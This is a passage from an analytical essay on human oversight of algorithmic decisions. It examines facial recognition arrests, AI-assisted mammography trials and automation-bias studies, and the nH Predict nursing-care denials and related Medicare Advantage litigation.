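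In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective immunity at that stage. But in cases like Williams's, where a lineup had apparently corroborated the match, a court that accepts any second opinion as corroboration would still allow the kind of arrest that Detroit's rules now prohibit.

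### The "human failsafe" in Bridges

The English Court of Appeal considered a different defence of human review in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Officers would stop someone only if two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on an alert. Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had broken the equality duty, which requires public bodies to properly consider the need to eliminate discrimination.

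The officers' review had impressed the lower court, which called it a failsafe. The Court of Appeal held that checking individual alerts did not satisfy the duty, which concerns how a public body makes its policies. The judges added that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers, which is why juries in criminal trials hear warnings about such mistakes. Above all, the force had never found out for itself whether the software was biased.

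An officer examined 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% concerned people he classed as white north European. But the force had deleted the data on everyone who passed the cameras without setting off an alert, so he could not calculate how often the software wrongly flagged people from each group, however carefully he reviewed the alerts. Everyone else was about three times as likely as white north Europeans to set off a false alert if that group made up 99.5% of passers-by, but less than a third as likely if it made up 95%.

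The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it hoped that every force planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to make sure it was not.

British forces have since obtained such evidence. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reported on the live system used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It found no statistically significant difference in false alerts by race or sex at the settings the forces were using, but at lower match thresholds the system wrongly flagged Black people more often. The choice of threshold can therefore create a disparity before any officer sees an alert. National police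 guidance on live facial recognition came out in 2022, after *Bridges*, and in December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework.

### When a match is only a lead

Police forces usually answer these criticisms by saying that a match is only an investigative lead. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes. Anonymous tips are often wrong too, and nobody thinks police should ignore them. If one lead in five is right and an officer can rule out the other four with a few discreet enquiries, the software may help solve serious crimes with little harm to innocent people. Coulson made the same distinction when she objected to a lawyer saying that her search had "identified" Williams.

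Officers can treat a match as proof even when it is labeled a lead. The ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had been warned that the match was not a positive identification and made the arrest anyway. This doesn't show that officers usually ignore the warning, because when an officer heeds it and drops the lead, there is no wrongful arrest to sue over.

A police force would have to record the outcome of every lead to find out what normally happens. If officers treat matches only as leads, the records should show that they drop many of them, for reasons such as the suspect having an alibi or a phone that was in another city. The records should also show that officers sometimes investigate more than one candidate from the list. When they make an arrest, the file should contain probable cause even without the match and every identification based on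 resemblance.

Detroit's settlement applies part of this test to past cases. It requires the police to audit arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition lead between 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The reporting rules for current cases are weaker. Each week the department must tell its civilian board how many searches it ran and how many produced a lead, and each year it must report how many investigations the technology assisted. Neither report has to include the number of leads that pointed to the wrong person.

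## Radiologists who read mammograms with AI

Breast screening programmes can usually learn which readings were wrong, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal the errors. Researchers can therefore measure how many errors radiologists correct, and how many they introduce, when they check an AI system's findings. This is harder in policing, where a force that drops a facial recognition lead may never learn whether the match was right.

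### Double reading and where AI enters it

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Either can propose recalling the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a further reading, called arbitration or consensus, decides. This system needs a lot of staff, and Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

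They describe three main uses of AI. It can replace the second reader. It can triage mammograms by scoring their risk, so that radiologists spend less time on low-risk ones and more on high-risk ones. Or it can support a radiologist's own reading, for instance by marking suspicious areas on the image.

Each use changes who can answer to a woman whose cancer the programme missed. If software replaces the second reader and neither it nor the radiologist detected the cancer, one person has to explain a decision that two people used to share. If the software flagged the cancer and the arbiters dismissed the flag, they should be able to say why. Under triage, a single reader can answer for their own reading but not for the lack of a second reading, because the hospital chose the score below which one reader was enough. When the software marks the image, the radiologist formally remains responsible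 for everything, including any influence the marks had.

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, hospitals in the European Union will also have to name qualified staff to supervise each system and give them the authority and technical means to turn it off, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which software triaged mammograms and marked the images. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1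 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before switching on the marks.

The table combines these results with the final ones, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. The counts of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

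| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

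Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The trial also met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It did not establish a decrease, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result when it says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

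The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Because the groups were formed at random, the extra 65 are probably mostly cancers that AI helped find early. Some might have surfaced years later, and others might never have caused harm. Even if the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would have been 78%, because each additional detection raises sensitivity. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

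The radiologists did not rubber-stamp the software's output. The researchers told them to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the flag was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the software put in that category. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision. That is plausible, but MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it could not measure how much the radiologists' decisions improved on the software's.

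A radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) listed other limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the benefits were equal across those groups.

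### When radiologists overrule a correct flag

Warren and colleagues came closer to measuring the drawbacks of human review. They replaced the second reader's opinion with the output of a Google system on past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. Because they had more than three years of follow-up, the researchers could count cancers that doctors had found only later.

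Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI system together flagged 32% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, those figures fell to 9% and 6%. Human review removed most of the system's potential for earlier diagnosis. The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI system, including 80 for cancers that the original screening had missed.

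But the arbiters also prevented many false alarms. They cleared about 3,900 women without cancer, which raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. In the process they cleared 117 women with cancer, including some whom only the human reader had flagged. They made roughly 33 correct clearances for each incorrect one. By the earlier formula for thresholds, their decisions were worthwhile on average if delaying a cancer diagnosis is less than 33 times as bad as recalling a woman needlessly. Many patients might put the ratio higher.

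Some of the 93 overruled flags were poor evidence. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the cases. In 36 of those, the system had marked the wrong place, so recalling the woman would have been right partly by luck. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. The arbiters often had the woman's earlier mammograms, and in about two-thirds of the overruled cases where they did, they said these had changed their decision. The extra information sometimes seems to have reassured them wrongly, although access to more information is normally a strength of human review.

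The AI arrangement did about as well as two human readers and needed 46% fewer screen readings. Arbitration increased, more than doubling at one centre, which offset part of this reduction. A different arrangement may keep more of the benefit. Labmate Online's *AI boosts breast cancer detection by over 10%, study shows* reports that a Scottish evaluation tested 17 ways to use an AI tool called Mia and found it best to have Mia replace one reader and also act as an additional safeguard, which raised cancer detection by 10.4%.

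### When the AI is deliberately wrong

Radiologists can fail by overruling a correct flag or by accepting a wrong suggestion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on accepting wrong suggestions, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

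| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The design probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic, because the researchers first gave participants a reason to trust the suggestions and then made 30% of them wrong. A wrong rating also doesn't always change a woman's care, because the two lowest categories both mean she needs no treatment for what the image shows. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, deals with this by grouping ratings that lead to the same treatment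 and scoring the trainees' management decisions separately.

Experience mattered more in a 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at the same 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Three readers at each level are too few to show that experts are unaffected. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes studies of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The written warnings about COMPAS scores had a similarly small effect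 on people's decisions.

Radiologists can also be more likely to correct an AI system's errors than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI system or a colleague. The researchers revealed the source in half of the cases. The odds that a second reader would correct a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI system. Revealing the source raised the share of errors that second readers corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI system read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

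The second readers were better at dismissing false alarms than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. Across human and AI first readings, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and 20 of 52 missed cancers. When the first reader misses a cancer, there is no mark to show the radiologist where to look again.

### Order, prevalence, fatigue and skill

These experiments suggest that a radiologist should form an opinion before seeing the AI system's. MASAI only partly followed this order, because its radiologists saw the overall score before they opened the image. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and any case the software scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this method beat conventional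 double reading. It keeps the initial readings independent of the AI but doesn't reduce their number.

MASAI's researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score early. They wanted them to know how common cancer was in the group they were reading, so that they would be more cautious about recalling low-scoring women and more alert with high-scoring ones. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, screening found cancer in one in 14 of those who scored 10 and in about one in 5,000 of those who scored 1 to 7. These rates are relevant evidence, but knowing them could also make a radiologist more likely to overlook the rare cancer in a low-scoring woman.

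Cancer prevalence also limits what experiments can show. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, compared with below 1% in ordinary screening. Radiologists who expect to find cancer in half of the images may examine them in a way that nobody could sustain through a normal week.

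In that week, a radiologist reads hundreds of images, most with no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this workload in Germany. Triage might reduce fatigue by cutting the number of readings, but it might also make the work more monotonous for the radiologist who reads the low-scoring images, with no colleague to catch a lapse. MASAI measured the number of readings but not the radiologists' fatigue.

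Loss of skill would take longer to appear. The clearest evidence so far comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real and extends to mammography, using AI may slowly make radiologists worse at catching its mistakes, which hospitals rely on them to do. Hospitals could guard against this by having radiologists read some mammograms without AI and comparing their results over time.

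### If the model does better alone

Suppose among 100 women with breast cancer, software working alone would find 90 and radiologists using the same software would find 85, with equal numbers of false alarms. Requiring a radiologist's approval would then delay treatment for five women, and some might die as a result.

Some doctors think medicine is already near this point. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that AI systems alone can do better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people with access to the same systems, although these tasks are only part of clinical practice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that language models have outperformed physicians at gathering information, diagnosing and recommending treatment.

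For mammograms the evidence is more mixed. Warren and colleagues cite a systematic review in which AI alone did as well as radiologists or better. But Sossavi and colleagues' system, working alone, found about the same share of cancers as human first readers and correctly cleared fewer healthy cases (71.5% against 84.5%). Software also improves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of the system used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

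Supporters of keeping the radiologist can argue that patients are owed more than accuracy. A patient may want an explanation, someone to take responsibility, and a doctor who asks what she wants. Patients with Parkinson's disease strongly preferred human oversight in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, but they were thinking of long-term care from doctors they know. A woman with a normal mammogram usually gets a letter and never meets the people who read her scan. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out of the MASAI trial, which suggests that few objected to AI with a radiologist involved, but is little evidence of whether they would accept AI alone.

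Other critics doubt that review provides these things. In a June 2026 viewpoint in The Lancet, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argued that human review of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. Their reasons are that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale, that a single supposedly neutral reviewer cannot detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and that clinicians lack the time and means to question the software's output.

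The third reason does not fit the screening studies well, because radiologists who reject most of the software's strongest warnings are doing more than reassuring people. That reason is more convincing for overworked clinics, and Abulibdeh and colleagues stress that doctors in poorer countries often have enormous numbers of patients. Their second reason applies even to excellent radiologists, who cannot tell from one mammogram whether the software misses more cancers in one group than another. Warren and colleagues looked for such differences and found none of note, but most of their subgroups contained too few cancers for a precise comparison.

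Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI output to be one part of a clinical discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that build and use AI to bear more of the liability. Other work supports the last proposal. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who believes a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and facing the consequences if the tool was right. The doctor therefore has a reason to accept the flag that is unrelated to the medical evidence. The legal scholar Nicholson Price also thinks that oversight depends too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

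### Separating detection from care

A hospital can ease the conflict between accuracy and human care by separating the job of reading images from the job of caring for patients. Deciding whether an image contains a suspicious area is a detection task. Biopsies and follow-up eventually show whether a tumour was present in most cases, and the patient's values have no bearing on the answer. If a proper trial showed that software alone was more accurate for all the main groups of patients, a hospital would have little reason to insist on a radiologist's reading. IDx-DR already screens for eye disease without an expert looking at each image.

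The level of suspicion that triggers a recall is a different matter, because it depends on how bad each kind of error is. A screening programme should set that level openly and take responsibility for it. It should also have radiologists re-examine the old mammograms of women who later develop interval cancers, so that those women can learn whether the cancer was visible and, if so, why nobody acted on it.

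Clinicians' judgement matters most when a woman reports symptoms or has a decision to make about her care. About 15% of the recalls in MASAI's AI group happened because women had reported symptoms, such as a lump, which the software did not take into account. A woman of 79 with severe heart failure may not want a biopsy for a small tumour that is unlikely to harm her in the years she has left. Another woman may have an intermediate-grade cancer confined to the milk ducts, which could become dangerous or stay harmless for the rest of her life. She needs a doctor who can explain that uncertainty, find out which risk she would rather take, and be responsible for the advice. The doctor doesn't need to have spotted the cancer to do this, and the hours that AI saves on reading mammograms could go towards these conversations.

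## Insurance doctors who approve denials of nursing care

A health insurer saves money when one of its doctors wrongly ends a patient's care, at least until the patient appeals, whereas a breast screening programme gains nothing when a radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag.

The main dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage that the US government otherwise gives directly to people over 65 and some disabled people. After a hospital stay, many patients go to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days. Medicare Advantage insurers often stop paying much sooner, saying the patient no longer needs that level of care. Many hire naviHealth to manage these decisions. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article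 *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

NaviHealth's model, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in nursing care by finding similar patients among about six million earlier ones. In *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of their reports for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe a case manager using the model. The case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other conditions, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help they need to reach the toilet. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, the model estimated 17 days.

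An estimate like this can be right on average but wrong for most of the people it describes. Suppose five similar patients needed 8, 10, 14, 20 and 33 days of care. The average is 17 days, but on day 17 two of the five still need care, one of them for another 16 days. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would harm the patients who recover most slowly, who are often the sickest.

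Predicting length of stay adds another problem. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay also depends on whether patients have family to help them, an accessible home and enough money to keep paying. The database therefore records when patients left, which may not be when they were ready to leave. NaviHealth says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If insurers cut some of those members' stays short, the shortened stays could lower the estimates for later patients. A doctor who checked an estimate against the database would not notice this, because the two would agree. When STAT investigated in 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the model's accuracy in practice.

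### One denial, from estimate to appeal

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth did not yet own. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days.

Under naviHealth's system, a case manager gathers the patient's records, runs the model and reviews the patient's progress. The case manager can approve more care but cannot refuse it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a doctor who makes the final decision. In Walter's case, naviHealth's assessments repeatedly referred to the model's prediction. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited the predicted 16.6 days when stating that she had recovered enough for her cover to end.

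The insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Walter appealed. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

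A doctor did review Walter's case but misused the estimate. A forecast based on other patients is useful for planning a discharge, but it's poor evidence that a particular patient has recovered when notes describe her condition that week.

UnitedHealth's own customers have had similar experiences. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying a few days after that, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She lost her first appeal to the insurer and her second to Livanta, an outside organisation that reviews Medicare disputes. A judge ruled in her favour in November, after she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

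Journalists found these two cases partly because the patients won, so readers can't use them to estimate how often such denials are wrong. Millam's case shows that a second reviewer, even one outside the company, may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Targets for staff and UnitedHealth's reply

Documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the model projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients. If the model projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101. A case manager who thought one patient needed ten extra days would have to cut nine days from the others' stays.

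Former employees said they could be fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for filing documents late. Most of her requests for longer stays had failed. In 2021, other employees complained that medical directors had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing."

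UnitedHealth replied that its medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria and not on a tool or a performance goal. It said the 1% target was one of several measures, did not apply to individual patients and was never the only basis for judging an employee. A senior manager said the company did not know of the complaints about antibiotics or the doctor's reading, and that it trains medical directors to read every document.

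UnitedHealth Group told the court in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that naviHealth has about 2,000 case managers and 122 medical directors. It said that only the medical directors can deny care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. According to the company, case managers use the model to help families prepare for a patient's return home and to help schedule reviews of whether the patient still qualifies.

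Even if all of that is true, the model has some influence over who loses cover. A patient with an estimate of 15 days will tend to face a review sooner than one with an estimate of 30, and the insurer can end payment at each review. A patient who is told that physicians make the decisions also learns very little about how they make them, because a physician may have studied the notes for an hour or looked only at the predicted date.

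### What the Lokken case has and hasn't established

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about three weeks of nursing care in July, then stopped. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his physical therapist's notes still described paralysis and weakness, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors.

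Two widely repeated figures from the complaint need correcting. The 90% error rate that the plaintiffs attribute to the model is their estimate of how often patients win on appeal, offered only "upon information and belief". It is weak evidence about denials that nobody appealed, and it doesn't measure how close the model's estimates were. The claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal comes from a study of insurance sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, which is a different kind of cover. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* repeated both figures when the lawsuit began in November 2023.

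In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court must therefore decide whether they did, as UnitedHealth usually says in its defence.

The next important ruling concerned evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents in several categories:

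- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- the savings on care after hospital stays that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- the performance reviews, pay and discipline of case managers and medical directors
- the oversight of the model by the company's AI Review Board
- the names of staff involved in ending cover for 300 members of the proposed class

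UnitedHealth does not have to produce the model's source code, data or rules. Withholding them matters less here than the trade secret did in the *Loomis* sentencing case, because the plaintiffs mainly need to know what happened to employees who disagreed with the model's estimate. The judge expressly postponed ruling on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

Over the summer, the two sides argued about damages. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because the price included a clinician review they did not get. On this theory, an insurer that skips the promised review harms the patient even if a careful doctor would have reached the same decision. UnitedHealth wanted to reply that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's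 *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to name their experts.

Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied all the central allegations and pointed out that the court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other customers. So far the court has ruled on which claims may proceed and what evidence the company must produce, but not on whether a model replaced a doctor.

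### Why 97% is not the model's error rate

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has published better figures on denials. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. NaviHealth, a contractor, handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

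These figures concern whether a patient could enter a facility, whereas the dispute about nH Predict is mostly about how long a patient could stay. Case managers once used the model for admission requests, but UnitedHealth Group says they stopped in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. If so, the 97% can't measure the model's errors. It may be better evidence about the doctors, since the company says a medical director approved every denial.

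The 97% figure also may not apply to patients whose coverage ends during a stay. Outside reviewers rejected appeals from several of the Lokken plaintiffs, some more than once.

Appealed denials may also differ from the rest. Hospitals and families probably appeal more often when the case is strong, and some may send records the first doctor never saw. But patients who are confused or alone may have good cases and never appeal.

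Suppose naviHealth receives 1,000 admission requests and denies 140. If patients appeal at the overall rate of 18%, they appeal about 25 denials, and insurers reverse about 24 of those. Nobody re-examines the 115 denials that patients don't appeal. The table shows how many of the 140 would be wrong under different assumptions about those 115.

| Share of the 115 that an appeal would reverse | Wrong denials among the 115 | Wrong denials among all 140 |
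|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 (17%) |
| 10% | 12 | 36 (26%) |
| 50% | 58 | 82 (59%) |
| 97%, the same as the appealed denials | 112 | 136 (97%) |

Even on the assumption most favourable to naviHealth, about one denial in six was wrong. The true share could be much higher, and more appeals by the people with the strongest cases would not narrow the range much. Independent doctors could narrow it by re-examining a random sample of the 115.

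Denial rates also varied from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Differences between patients may explain some of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain a more than 50-fold difference. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Employees told Ross and Herman that, until November 2023, naviHealth barred front-line staff from approving most requests from nursing home residents and sent the requests to doctors, who usually denied them. NaviHealth disputed this and said that these cases needed a doctor because they were complex.

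### What the law asks of the reviewing doctor

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. The complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. If the allegation is true, the doctors could not have read the files and were rubber-stamping the denials.

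Some states now try to prevent this by regulating the doctor's role in denials. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The doctor must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also requires any AI tool involved to use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about a group.

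Such laws would forbid what Cigna's doctors allegedly did. They might have helped Walter less, because the medical director in her case could have claimed to have weighed her records as well as the estimate. An outsider who reads a short denial letter can't tell whether the doctor relied on the prediction heavily or solely. The laws' central requirements for the doctor also don't address staff targets, so an employer may still track the days of care even if a medical director is free to disagree with the model.

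State laws may not reach Medicare Advantage patients, for the same reason Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims. Those patients depend mainly on federal rules. Since 2024, their insurers have had to decide medical necessity from the individual's circumstances, and a physician or another appropriate health professional has to review any denial. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending nursing care, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient. Requiring a reassessment is more useful than requiring only a professional's approval, because the clinician has to look at new evidence. A regulator could check whether the file contains an examination from the week of the denial.

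### Incentives and the right to appeal

Insurers have a legitimate reason to question how long patients stay in nursing homes. Many patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. One former case manager who criticised naviHealth's management still thought the model was useful for planning. Nursing homes also earn more when patients stay longer, and some have billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or did not receive. So a patient's own facility is not a neutral judge of when to end the stay, and a second opinion from someone with no stake in the answer could be valuable.

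Losing nearly every appeal costs an insurer little when few people appeal, since it usually has to pay only what it should have paid at the start. In the example of 140 denials, suppose each refused admission would have cost $10,000 and every refusal was wrong. The insurer would pay for the 24 patients who won their appeals and keep the $1.16 million it owed to the other 116. It would lose some of that if patients fell at home and returned to hospital, and it would have to pay staff to handle the appeals.

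A case manager with a 1% target has a personal reason to agree with the model. The published documents do not show whether medical directors had the same target, which is one reason the directors' performance reviews matter in the Lokken case. If a court blamed only the doctor who signed a denial, that doctor could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the managers who set the targets.

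An insurer can't assume that patients who don't appeal have accepted the decision. Many people who believed a denial was wrong would still give up if they didn't know the reasons for it or couldn't afford to wait. Millam's daughter made about 100 phone calls to find out why the payments had stopped and where her mother could go. A lawyer who represents such patients told STAT that she often saw the model's report only after filing a legal complaint, although naviHealth says it routinely shares the findings. Patients who appeal while in a nursing home also risk owing thousands of dollars if they lose.

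Winning an appeal may not help for long, either. Glennette Kell, one of the Lokken plaintiffs, had a metal frame holding her leg still when UnitedHealthcare first ended her cover in September 2023. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, an outside reviewer restored it on 27 September, but the insurer had sent her a second denial the day before. She lost her next appeal in October. After each denial, she asked which doctor had made the decision, and the company would not tell her. A former case manager told STAT that naviHealth almost always issued a new denial after a patient won. The company says repeat denials can have good reasons, such as a family finishing a wheelchair ramp.

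An appeal can correct the occasional failure of a sound procedure, but it can't make up for a poor first review, because it does nothing for the people who never use it. Few people appeal ordinary court judgments either, yet those judgments are still considered legitimate. A defendant at a trial hears the evidence, answers it and knows who is deciding, so the verdict has some claim to acceptance before any appeal. Higher courts would also intervene if they were reversing 95% of the verdicts they reviewed. An insurer that has reversed 24 of 25 appealed denials has good reason to re-examine the other 115 without waiting for those patients to ask.

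## Admissions officers who see a predicted score

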